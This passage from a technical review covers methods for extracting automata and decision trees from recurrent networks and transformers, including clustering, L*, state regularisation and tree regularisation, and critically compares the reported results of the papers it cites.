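All four rows differ, so these beginnings must lead to four different states. The beginning 00 would give the same row as the empty string, so L\* treats both as leading to the same state. If that is wrong, an equivalence query eventually returns a counterexample, which L\* uses to extend the table. If all its queries are answered correctly, L\* finds the smallest correct automaton in time that grows only polynomially with the automaton's number of states.

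Answering a membership query only requires running the network on the string, but an equivalence query would require a comparison on infinitely many strings. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, explain how Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav got around this in 2018. The 2018 method divides the space of hidden vectors into regions to make a second, rough automaton, and steps through it in parallel with the one L\* proposes. When the two conflict, either the proposed automaton disagrees with the network on some string, which gives L\* its counterexample, or one region covers two different states and the method splits it. The method stops when it finds no more conflicts or runs out of time.

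### Five designs compared on seven grammars

Wang and colleagues used clustering to compare five kinds of recurrent network. They represented each symbol by a separate input that is 1 when the network reads that symbol and 0 otherwise, which makes the differences between three of the designs easy to see. If s is the old hidden vector and the network reads symbol k, the new hidden vector is

- Elman network: φ(W·s + uₖ + b)
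- second-order network: φ(Wₖ·s)
- multiplicative-integration (MI) network: tanh((α ⊗ uₖ + β₁) ⊗ (W·s) + β₂ ⊗ uₖ + b)

Here φ is the activation function, uₖ holds the input weights for symbol k, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In an Elman network, the symbol only adds a fixed vector. A second-order network has a separate weight matrix for each symbol, so the symbol can completely change what happens to the old hidden vector. An MI network is in between. It uses one matrix for all symbols, but the symbol rescales the result for each unit.

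The other two designs, LSTM and GRU, use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old values the network keeps. A GRU's new hidden vector is z ⊗ s + (1 − z) ⊗ h, where z is a vector of gates, s is the previous hidden vector, and h is a newly computed candidate. An LSTM also carries a second vector, the cell state, from step to step.

A second-order network can compute the states of grammar 5 with two tanh units. The first unit's value, a, becomes tanh(−3a) when the network reads a 1, which reverses its sign, and tanh(3a) when it reads a 0, which keeps the sign. The second unit reverses its sign on a 0 and keeps it on a 1. If both units start near 1, the first is positive whenever the number of 1s so far is even, and the second is positive whenever the number of 0s is even. The hidden vectors therefore form four tight groups at the corners of a square, which are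 easy to find by clustering. An Elman network cannot copy this arrangement because its weight from a to the next value of a is the same for both symbols, so it has to spread the information over more units.

For each grammar, all designs had about the same number of parameters, and every network reached 100% accuracy on its training strings. Wang and colleagues trained each design from ten random starting values of the hidden vector and extracted an automaton for every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per design and grammar. They recorded the automata's average accuracy on test strings and the share of automata that made no errors.

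On the easier grammars, every design sometimes gave a correct automaton, and with a large enough K the average accuracy came close to 100%. But apart from grammar 1, the share of correct automata rarely exceeded 50% for most designs. For Elman networks on grammar 2 it was only about 10%, even though the automata were close to 100% accurate. This is partly because K was sometimes too small. Three groups can never give the four states of grammar 5, so even a perfect method would succeed in at most 120 of the 130 extractions on that grammar.

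On grammars 5 and 6, only second-order and MI networks gave correct automata. The MI result on grammar 5 is uncertain, since elsewhere in the paper only second-order networks reach 100% accuracy on that grammar. Elman, LSTM and GRU networks failed on both grammars, although LSTMs and GRUs learned the training strings fastest.

Wang and colleagues suggest that multiplying the symbol with the hidden vector tends to produce well-separated states, while a gated network may keep its states in overlapping regions and use the gates to tell them apart. K-means, which groups vectors by distance, would then fail even if the network had learned the grammar. They did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation for LSTMs is that clustering only the hidden vectors misses the memory held in the cell state, but this can't explain the failure with GRUs, which have no cell state.

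A third possibility is that some of the networks had not learned the grammar. Wang and colleagues required the networks to be perfectly accurate only on the training strings. They then compared the extracted automata with the grammar, which measured the automata's accuracy rather than their fidelity to the networks. If an LSTM made mistakes on other strings, the four-state automaton would not describe it correctly, and the extraction method would not be at fault for failing to produce that automaton.

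Differences in network size also make the grammars harder to compare. The networks for grammar 5 had about 25 times as many parameters as those for the easy grammars, and those for grammar 6 had about nine times as many, so the poor results on these two could reflect network size as well as the difficulty of the task. Comparing designs on a single grammar is fairer, but networks with equal numbers of parameters have hidden layers of different widths. With 30,100 parameters, a second-order network has about 100 hidden units and an Elman network about 170, according to the paper's formulas.

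The activation function also had some effect. Elman networks with tanh units had the worst success rates on most grammars, and second-order networks usually did worse with tanh than with the sigmoid function, whose outputs range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues left out ReLU because its outputs have no upper limit, which makes clustering harder.

Some networks without multiplication succeed where Elman networks fail. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes networks that add their inputs as Elman networks do but have two recurrent layers. After training only on short strings, they often classified every test string correctly, up to a length of 1,000, and they behaved like finite automata.

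### Hidden size

*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) trained second-order networks of different widths on grammar 3. Networks with more than 20 hidden units gave the correct automaton for most values of K, while the smallest networks did so only for a narrow range. Greater width made extraction easier, presumably because the states had more room to separate. In the exact conversion of ReLU networks, by contrast, extra units add rules, whereas they need not change the result of clustering if the vectors still form the same groups.

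Dave and colleagues trained much smaller networks, whose hidden layers had between one and five times as many units as the grammar's automaton has states. They compared LSTM, GRU, second-order and MI networks on the seven Tomita grammars and four Dyck grammars, which accept strings of correctly balanced brackets. They trained each combination of design, grammar and hidden size ten times, with different random seeds. For the Tomita grammars, they also trained a second set of networks and stopped training early.

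The abstract gives a total of 3,600 networks, but the methods section gives 3,200. The calculation in the appendix also gives 3,200, because it includes only two of the four Dyck grammars used in the experiments. Including all four gives 3,600, so the abstract is probably right.

On grammar 6, second-order networks with six hidden units had the same accuracy in all ten runs. The standard deviation was about 16 percentage points for LSTMs, 24 for GRUs and 26 for MI networks. Second-order networks also had the highest average accuracy at every hidden size. These results support the 2018 result for second-order networks but not for MI networks, whose advantage may depend on having many more parameters.

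The earlier study matched its networks by number of parameters, and Dave and colleagues matched theirs by number of hidden units. Second-order networks did better in both studies. Extra parameters don't explain their lead in the later study, at least over LSTMs, which had more parameters at both ends of the range tested on grammar 6 (112 against 43 with three hidden units, and 1,276 against 931 with fifteen).

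On the Dyck grammars, the networks' accuracy rose with hidden size and then levelled off. LSTMs and GRUs came close to 100% with fewer hidden units than the other designs, and GRUs were the most accurate overall. But the automata that clustering extracted from second-order networks were more accurate than those from GRUs over a wider range of hidden sizes. No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth, because it would have to count without limit, so any automaton extracted here is an approximation that works to a certain depth. GRUs may have learned something that a finite automaton approximates less well.

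### Large automata from imperfect networks

Dave and colleagues also found that, on the Tomita grammars, clustering and L\* gave automata of similar accuracy but very different size. Grammar 5 needs only four states. The largest automata L\* extracted for it had more than 200 states for three of the network designs and about 150 for MI networks, while most of those from clustering had fewer than ten.

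The paper doesn't make clear which networks gave the largest automata. The abstract attributes the automata with more than 100 states to networks whose training had stopped early, but the main text reports the figures above before discussing those networks. The difference may not matter much, since some of the fully trained networks were also far from perfect.

The early-stopped networks were trained until they passed 85% accuracy on a separate set of strings, and none exceeded 90%. On these networks, L\* was unstable for grammars 5 and 6 and found no valid automaton for LSTMs and GRUs on grammars 3 and 7. Clustering produced fairly stable automata throughout, and those from second-order networks were the most stable. On the Dyck grammars, some automata that L\* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs did worse than guessing, with accuracy below 50%.

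Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better method, especially for imperfect networks. That is right if the goal is to recover the grammar, but they too measured accuracy rather than fidelity to the network. L\* is designed to reproduce the network's behavior, including its mistakes, and scattered mistakes may need many additional states. Clustering never returns more than K states and discards rare transitions, which removes many of the mistakes from the extracted automaton. Some of the very large automata could therefore have been more faithful to their networks than the small ones, although they could also have come from searches that ran out of time.

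### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), which predates all these experiments, Kolen raised a more basic doubt about clustering, arguing that it can create the automaton it is supposed to find. Two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead groups hidden vectors by distance, and two nearby vectors can lead to different outputs for some future input.

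One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. The output is A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the rule gives the same outputs for seven steps. At the eighth step the numbers are 0.800 and 0.056, and the outputs are C and A. An extraction method that grouped the two starting numbers into one state would find that the same state leads to different outputs, so the rule would appear random even though it is deterministic. Smaller groups only delay the split, because the distance between the numbers doubles at every step.

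Recurrent networks can behave in the same way. Kolen built one with three hidden units and started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The outputs first differed at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the points had spread over the whole region where the network operates.

Kolen's second argument concerns the choice of groups. In his example, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Wheels of many different speeds together produce a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because the second run has to match the first, however long it is. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the language belongs to an even more complex class. The wheels are the same in both cases, so the complexity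 comes from how the observer divides the circle.

Kolen's objection applies to anyone who uses the extracted automaton to explain the network, but Kolen accepts that it doesn't matter to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then throws the network away.

The 2017 study by Wang and colleagues was partly a reply to Kolen. They trained ten second-order networks per grammar from random starting values of the hidden vector and made 130 extractions from them. On average, 75% of the automata were correct, ranging from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1. Once K was large enough, the starting values made almost no difference.

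This answers only part of the objection. It shows that different networks of this kind usually lead to the same correct automaton, so the automaton isn't an accident of one training run. But Kolen argued that nearby hidden vectors within one network can drift apart over a long string, and two other results from the study suggest that this, or something like it, happens. On grammar 3, clustering gave the correct automaton after ten passes through the training data, when the network still made mistakes. In another test, two networks with nine hidden units classified every short test string correctly, while the automata extracted from them were only 93% and 98% accurate. On strings of up to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors and the automata fewer. Wang and colleagues count this in favour of extraction, but it also means that the automata did not describe what the networks did with long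 strings.

Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, take a position between the two. They accept that recurrent networks can reliably represent an automaton's states as regions of hidden vectors. But they also describe networks that learn to predict languages no finite automaton can recognize, by using how the hidden vector moves within a region. A finite automaton extracted from such a network must leave out part of what the network has learned.

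### Training a network to use a few states

Training can restrict the hidden vectors if the problem is that they can lie anywhere. Das and Mozer had already tried this before Kolen wrote. They assumed that each hidden vector is one of a finite set of states with some noise added, and their design clusters the vectors while the network learns.

A recent version comes from Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*. Their method adds k learned vectors, called centroids, to an ordinary recurrent network. At each step the network computes a vector u as usual and then compares it with every centroid sᵢ:

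αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ)

The values αᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of moving to each centroid. The new hidden vector is the average of the centroids weighted by these probabilities, α₁s₁ + … + αₖsₖ. Lowering the temperature τ shifts weight toward the centroid with the largest product u·sᵢ. If the products for three centroids are 4, 1 and 0, the first centroid gets a weight of 94% at a temperature of 1 and 99.7% at 0.5. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the hidden vector always equals one of the centroids. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert prove that, for networks without a cell state, the transitions in this limit are exactly those of a DFA.

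Extraction no longer needs a clustering step, because the states are the centroids. The method follows the most probable centroid at each step and keeps the most frequent transition for each pair of centroid and symbol. It recovered the correct minimal automaton for grammars 1 to 4 and 7 from state-regularised GRUs with 50 centroids. Each network used only as many centroids as its grammar needs. State regularisation hardly changed the training time.

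Grammars 5 and 6 are missing from this list because Wang, Lawrence and Niepert trained a state-regularised GRU only if the ordinary GRU reached 100% training accuracy within an hour. The method's successes are therefore all on grammars for which ordinary GRUs had also given correct automata in the 2018 comparison. It succeeded every time on these grammars, whereas clustering often failed, but whether it would help on the two hardest grammars is unknown.

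State regularisation can also help networks handle strings longer than those they trained on, though mainly when combined with another change. The table gives error rates on palindromes, strings whose second half mirrors the first. Peepholes are connections that let an LSTM's gates read the cell state.

| Network | Up to 100 symbols | Up to 200 | Up to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 31.2% | 42.0% | 47.7% |
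| LSTM with peepholes | 28.4% | 36.2% | 41.5% |
| State-regularised LSTM | 28.0% | 36.0% | 44.6% |
| State-regularised LSTM with peepholes | 10.5% | 16.7% | 29.8% |

Each change alone made little difference, but together they cut the errors by more than a third even on the longest strings. In plots of one such network, trained on balanced brackets, the hidden vector switched between just two states, accept and reject, while a unit in the cell state counted the open brackets. The combination may have helped because, with only a few hidden states available, the network had to keep its count in the cell state, where the peepholes let the gates use it.

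An automaton extracted from this LSTM would have two states and leave out the counter, which the network mainly relies on. The proof that a state-regularised network behaves as an automaton applies to designs without a cell state. These are the easiest to turn into automata, but they did poorly on a harder task, reading handwritten digits one pixel at a time. The state-regularised GRU had an error rate of 13.6% and a simple recurrent network 31.9%, though neither had finished learning in the time allowed. The state-regularised LSTM with peepholes, which has a cell state, had an error rate of 0.8%.

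The LSTM with peepholes also became less accurate when it had to use a single centroid as its state at each step instead of averaging the centroids, although averaging only approximates an automaton. Its error rate rose from 0.8% to 4.1% or 6.7% on the digits, depending on how it chose the centroid, and from 9.2% to about 11% on film reviews, where the same LSTM without state regularisation had an error rate of 10.3%.

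On the reviews, only a few of the learned states, or centroids, had a clear meaning. The words most likely to move one network to one centroid were "no", "worst", "terrible" and "poorly", while those for another centroid included "loved" and "definitely". A third was associated with "not", "or", "italian" and "never", which is harder to interpret.

### Automata from transformers

A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all the symbols of a string together and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions. It has no hidden vector that it updates from symbol to symbol, and researchers disagree about whether such a network has states to extract.

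Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, treat transformers as having no real states. They first train a recurrent model to imitate how the transformer's internal summary of a string changes as the string gets longer, then apply L\* to the recurrent model. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton reflects the recurrent model's internal regions rather than the transformer's. They also consider the extra step unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises one of these languages must in effect compute the automaton's state from the whole string, even if it never passes through the earlier states one by one. They therefore apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the values just before the transformer's output layer.

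Adriaensen and Maene extracted Moore machines, which are automata that attach a label to every state instead of only "accept" or "reject". They trained small one-layer transformers to predict the state of a known automaton, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on strings of 100. With three transformers for each of six simple languages, the method recovered the correct machine in 17 of 18 cases, nearly always in less than a third of a second. As with recurrent networks, a correct machine did not always describe the transformer perfectly. For one language, all three extracted machines were correct but agreed with the transformers on only 95% of the last ten positions in the test strings.

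The seventh language was parity, which needs an automaton with only two states. The transformers predicted correctly for about the first 17 symbols on average and were no better than chance near the end of the test strings. The extracted automata did not describe the transformers well, matching their predictions at those positions about half the time. When a transformer's behaviour breaks down on longer strings, the search can keep adding states until the 30-second time limit and then return a large automaton.

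Other researchers have proved that a transformer can compute parity, so the obstacle is that training doesn't find a way to do it. Second-order recurrent networks learn grammar 5, which involves tracking two parities at once. Here the architecture affects extraction by changing the function the network learns. If a network doesn't compute parity, no extraction method could find a two-state parity machine that describes it.

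The choice of training examples can also change the extracted machine. Many automata have a garbage state, which they enter once a string can no longer become valid, and which they never leave. Adriaensen and Maene found that transformers trained only on valid strings do not represent this state. Such a transformer has learned the wrong language but can still get a perfect score on a common measure that counts only how many valid strings it accepts, whereas the extracted machine reveals the error.

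## Tree regularisation

State regularisation trains a recurrent network to use only a few states, which makes an automaton easier to extract. Similarly, tree regularisation makes a decision tree easier to extract by adding a training penalty that grows with the length of the tree needed to imitate the network. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for settings such as hospitals, where a doctor may want to work through a prediction by hand.

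This is a pedagogical method, so the penalty can shorten the tree only by changing some of the network's answers, but pruning and polarisation can reorganise a network internally while barely changing its answers.

### Measuring the length of a decision

At intervals during training, the method runs the network on a set of training examples and converts each output into yes or no. A standard tree learner grows a tree that predicts these answers from the inputs, and a pruning step removes branches that don't help on separate data. The method then counts how many tests each example passes on its way to a leaf. The average of these counts is the average path length, written Ω(W) because it depends on the network's weights W. Training minimises

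prediction error + λ · Ω(W)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that a tree predicts which patients will need a ventilator and has three tests in a row. The first test settles 70% of patients, the second settles another 20%, and the third settles the remaining 10%. The average path length is

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4

A balanced tree with three tests sends every patient through two of them, so its average is 2. The two trees have the same number of nodes, but the unbalanced one gets the lower penalty. With other patients, if the first test settled only 10% and the third settled 70%, the unbalanced tree would average 2.6 and get the higher penalty.

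Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the number of nodes because it counts the steps a person has to take for a typical case. A node count would penalise a tree that handles most cases quickly but needs detailed logic for a few outliers. However, their measure barely penalises very complicated logic for rare cases. If 2% of the patients in the example had to go through ten more tests, the average would rise by only 0.2, although those tests would make up most of the tree.

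### A second network that predicts the path length

Gradient-based training relies on measuring how the penalty responds to a small change in each weight. The true path length doesn't provide a usable measure, because most small changes leave every answer, and therefore the tree, the same, while an occasional one flips an answer and rearranges the tree. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the average path length from the main network's weights. The surrogate's output changes smoothly with those weights, so training can use its gradient instead.

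The surrogate has one hidden layer of 25 units. It learns from pairs (Wⱼ, Ω(Wⱼ)), each consisting of one setting of the main network's weights and the path length of the tree grown for it. If Ω̂ is the surrogate's prediction, its training minimises

Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))²

plus a small penalty on its own weights. Each step of the main training supplies only one pair, so there are few at the start. Wu and colleagues add random weight settings and settings from separate runs without the penalty. Later, the early pairs no longer resemble the current network, so the surrogate relearns from recent ones.

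On the real data sets, the model that estimates path length from the network's weights typically learned from 100 pairs of weights and path lengths, while the largest sepsis network had 41,400 weights. It can hardly learn how path length depends on the weights in general from so few pairs, but its estimates only have to be roughly right near the current weights during training.

With 100 hidden units instead of 25, the surrogate predicted the path length extremely well for a few steps and then quickly got worse. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues describe further problems in two later papers, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019, an extended account of the method) and *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and repeated runs often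 ended in different solutions. If the main network changed too fast, the surrogate only memorised the latest path lengths.

Part of the surrogate's error came from the tree learner, which considered a random selection of inputs at each split and so could give different path lengths for the same weights. Holding the random choices constant cut the surrogate's mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.024. In a separate comparison, adding blends of recent weight settings to the surrogate's training data cut the error from 0.069 to 0.015.

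A bad surrogate pushes the main network towards weights that don't shorten the tree. It doesn't make the reported results wrong, because the experiments measure path lengths on real trees.

### Hospital records and speech

The first test used a network with three hidden layers that learned whether points in a square lie above a parabola. Wu and colleagues compared their method with two common penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares). Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the network's decision boundary into a nearly straight line, and accuracy was poor. A strong tree penalty produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, which suits a tree that tests one input at a time.

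The main experiments used GRUs, the gated recurrent networks from the previous section. The sepsis data cover 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 measurements every hour and five outcomes to predict. The HIV data cover 53,236 patients and fifteen outcomes. The speech task is to detect consonants such as "b" and "g" that stop the flow of air. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

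| Task | Gain in AUC over L1 and L2 | At path lengths of | Fidelity of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.05 to 0.1 | 2 to 10 | 81% to 93% |
| HIV, low count of immune cells | 0.03 to 0.15 | 10 to 15 | 84% |
| HIV, keeping to the treatment | 0.03 to 0.05 | 19 to 25 | 90% |
| Speech | 0.05 to 0.1 | 20 to 30 | 85% |

The extended paper gives a different range for sepsis and speech, 0.05 to 0.15 at path lengths of 20 to 30. The fidelity figures come from networks with 50 units, while the AUC comparisons used networks with 75 or 100.

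In this table, the AUC is measured on the network and the path length on the tree, and the two models disagree on 7% to 19% of test cases. A doctor who works through the tree by hand gets the tree's answer, and the comparison doesn't measure how accurate that answer is. Wu and colleagues argue that perfect fidelity would in some sense be undesirable, because the network should use its flexibility on examples that are hard for a small tree. That makes sense for the predictions, but it makes the tree least reliable as a description of the network on the hardest cases.

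An intensive-care specialist who examined the sepsis trees found the one for ventilation sensible because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. The tree's fidelity to the network was also the lowest among the five sepsis outcomes, at 81%, so some of the odd predictions may have come from the tree rather than the network.

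In a synthetic task with a known rule, the correct output was "yes" when a hidden process was in its first state and feature 0 was on. Under a strong penalty, the extracted tree predicted "yes" when features 0 and 3 were on and feature 4 was off. Wu and colleagues call this consistent with the true rule. But according to their published probabilities, feature 3 is on only half the time in the first state, so the tree seems to miss about half of the "yes" cases.

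They also combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model (HMM), which describes a sequence as random moves between a limited number of hidden states. On speech, one such hybrid reached an AUC of 0.929 with a path length of 10.1, but that path length covers only the GRU's contribution. A tree that imitates a standalone HMM of the same size has a path length of 63.8, so the whole hybrid is much harder to follow than a path length of 10.1 would imply.

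### A small tree for each region

One small tree may not suit every input. Doctors, for example, don't expect the same rules to apply to surgical and non-surgical patients. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into regions in advance and train a single network that a small tree can approximate in each region.

Penalising the sum of the regions' path lengths doesn't work well. Suppose the path length is 2 in an easy region and 8 in a difficult one. If the network starts to output "no" throughout the easy region, the sum falls by 2, as much as if the path length in the difficult region had fallen from 8 to 6. In the experiments, this penalty often reduced the simpler region to a single output and left the other complex.

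Penalising only the region with the longest path prevented this, but training then took about 900 passes through the data, nine times as many as with other penalties. This was probably because the penalty alternated between two regions, and each grew more complex while the other was being simplified. The solution was SparseMax, a function that gives weight only to the few regions with the longest paths. It subtracts the same number from every path length and replaces negative results with zero, using the number that makes the results add up to 1. For path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, it subtracts 4.3 and returns weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

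The extended paper tests this on an artificial task with five adjoining rectangles, each with its own simple boundary. The networks learned from 250 points, some of them mislabelled.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length per region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all regions | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| SparseMax over regions | 93.1% | 8.2 |

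The regional penalties had an advantage here because they used the true borders of the rectangles, which the other methods had to infer from the data. On four standard data sets, a clustering algorithm supplied the regions instead, and the regional penalty still gave the best accuracy at short path lengths. However, those clusters may not match categories that people understand, which Wu and colleagues call essential.

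The sepsis experiments met this condition by grouping patients by how severe their organ failure was or by hospital unit. A specialist who read nine of the resulting trees said the groups fitted his way of thinking about patients. But grouping also increases the number of trees to read, to 25 for five outcomes in five hospital units, and the average path length per region doesn't reflect that number.

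### L1-orthogonal regularisation

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, looked for a penalty that training can calculate directly from the weights, with no trees or surrogate. If only one weight of a first-layer unit is non-zero, the unit tests a single input, as a node in an ordinary tree does. An L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero, but many units may then test the same input. A second penalty therefore encourages the units' weight vectors to be orthogonal (at right angles) and of length 1. The two together are

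λ₁ · Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖₁ + λ₂ · Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖₁

Here Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, with one column per unit; I is the identity matrix; and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. An example with two units and two inputs shows why both parts matter.

| Weights of the two units | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71) | 2.84 | about 0 |
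| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

In the first pair, both units test the same input and ignore the other. The second pair is orthogonal, but both units mix the inputs. Only the third pair does well on both sums. The argument applies less directly to later layers, where a unit with one non-zero weight tests a single hidden unit rather than an input.

For each data set and penalty, Schaaf and colleagues looked for the settings that gave the shortest tree while the network still matched the AUC of an unpenalised network. They then measured the fidelity of trees extracted with those settings on five random splits of the data.

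| Data | No penalty | L1 only | L1-orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Iris flowers | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Breast cancer | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| Titanic survivors | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| Mushrooms | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Income | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Hospital readmission | 81% | – | 92% |

The combined penalty's gain over no penalty is large for hospital readmission and small elsewhere. Its gain over L1 alone never exceeds three percentage points, although on some data sets it also produced much shorter trees. On the parabola, only tree regularisation combined short trees with high accuracy. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that this is due to the small number of inputs and the curved boundary. With two inputs, at most two of the first layer's 100 units can have weight vectors at right angles to each other.

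The new penalty was much faster than tree regularisation. Training on the breast-cancer data took 6.4 seconds instead of 471, and it was about 30 and 67 times faster on the two other data sets. Wu and colleagues had reported a much smaller slowdown from tree regularisation on speech, where a pass through the data took 3,977 seconds with retraining of the surrogate and 2,117 without, and retraining was necessary only every 25 passes. Training the surrogate may take up a larger share of the time when the data set is small. Schaaf and colleagues also failed to make tree regularisation work on their five larger data sets, because stronger penalties didn't reliably shorten the trees.

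A stronger L1-orthogonal penalty raised fidelity but tended to make the result depend more on the random starting weights. On the income data, the strongest setting gave trees with an average path length of 1.7 and a fidelity that rounds to 100%. Yet when ten networks were trained from different starting weights, all ten trees agreed on only 82% of cases. Since the trees matched their networks so closely, most of that disagreement must come from the networks having learned different functions.

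One mushroom tree tested only whether the mushroom is odourless. Schaaf and colleagues consider it too short to support meaningful conclusions about the network, and prefer a tree with an average path length of 6.1. But a one-test tree fully describes the network's yes-or-no answers if it is faithful. The more serious problem is the network's AUC of 0.88, which shows how little it had learned about mushrooms.

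### How much accuracy the penalty costs

Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in a survey of methods that combine neural networks with decision trees, object that these penalties prevent a network from forming arbitrary decision boundaries and so cost some accuracy. *Beyond Sparsity* claims the opposite, that its networks become easier to follow "without sacrificing predictive power". Its appendix has enough figures to test both claims. These are for speech:

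| GRU units | Penalty strength λ | AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| 75 | 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| 75 | 100 | 0.891 | 40.1 |
| 75 | 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| 75 | 700 | 0.863 | 25.1 |
| 75 | 800 | 0.747 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.945 | 49.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.917 | 42.6 |

Wu and colleagues describe trees with path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to follow by hand. On speech, the penalty lowered AUC by about 0.1 when path lengths were slightly above 25, and by about 0.2 when they were slightly below. At a path length of 22.7, the network did worse than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs, which had an AUC of 0.775 and a path length of 23.5. The objection is therefore correct for the trees that people could use. Still, at a path length of 28.4, the penalised network was more accurate than a tree grown directly from the data, which had an AUC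 of 0.867 and a path length of 59.2.

A mild penalty can shorten the decision paths without reducing accuracy. In the sepsis network with 100 units, a strength of 70 reduced the total path length for the five outcomes from 94.2 to 61.0, and the AUC rose very slightly for all five. The unpenalised network was probably fitting noise, since a network with 30 units was more accurate on every outcome. In that case, restricting the decision boundary removes errors as well as useful detail. At a strength of 5,000, the total path length was 26.1, about five tests per outcome, but the AUC for ventilation had fallen from 0.878 to 0.675.

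The appendix also makes it possible to compare a penalty with a narrower network, which the paper's main plots do not. Without a penalty, the paths through the trees generally became longer as the networks became wider. On speech, the path length rose from 42.6 with one unit to 69.0 with 75. Since the trees are fitted only to the networks' predictions, the wider networks must have learned functions that are harder for a tree to imitate.

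For moderately short trees, reducing the network's width worked better than the penalty. On speech, the network with five units had an AUC of 0.945 at a path length of 49.3, while the penalised network with 75 units had 0.929 at 46.7. On sepsis, the unpenalised network with five units had an AUC of 0.880 for ventilation at a total path length of 45.4, while the penalised network with 100 units had 0.834 at 48.2. The penalty was needed only to produce trees shorter than those a narrow network produced with reasonable accuracy.

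The HIV results don't follow this pattern. The network with five units was less accurate than the one with 100 on all four outcomes in the table, and its total path length was not much shorter (58.3 compared with 67.2). The appendix gives only one figure for each setting, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences on all the tasks.

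## Networks designed so that rules can be read from their weights

Tree regularisation produces a network that a short decision tree can imitate, but the network's weights remain as hard to read as before. Another approach restricts the units so that each unit's weights translate directly into a rule. Researchers have done this with feedforward networks since the early 1990s, and more recently with transformers trained so that they can be converted into programs.

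### Networks built from approximate rules

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) build a network from rules written by an expert, train it on examples and then extract a corrected set of rules. In an earlier paper, they explain that the expert's rules need not be complete or correct.

Suppose an expert believes that a DNA sequence has a certain function if conditions a, b and c all hold. The network gets a unit for this conclusion, with a weight of 4 from each condition and a bias of -10. The total is 2 when all three conditions hold and at most -2 otherwise, so the unit computes the expert's rule. Other inputs also connect to the unit, with weights near zero, in case the expert has overlooked something. After training, the unit might look like this:

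| | a | b | c | d | e | f | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | -0.1 | -9.9 |

The extraction method replaces the four nearly equal weights with their average, 4.05, and drops e and f, whose weights are too small to change the outcome. Only the number of true conditions then matters. Two true conditions give a total of -1.8 and three give 2.25, so the rule is "3 of {a, b, c, d}". This rule agrees with the trained unit on all 64 combinations of inputs and includes condition d, which the expert had missed.

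Averaging the weights works because they start in groups and training leaves the weights within each group close together. If a group's weights had ended up at 1, 2, 3 and 4, averaging them would have changed what the unit does.

Towell and Shavlik report that the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks. They also report that the rules were better than those from earlier extraction methods and from methods that correct an expert's rules directly, without a network. They judged the rules comprehensible to people. However, a knowledge-based network differs from an ordinary one in both its connections and its starting weights, so it is unclear from these results which of the two makes extraction easier.

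### Soft weight-sharing

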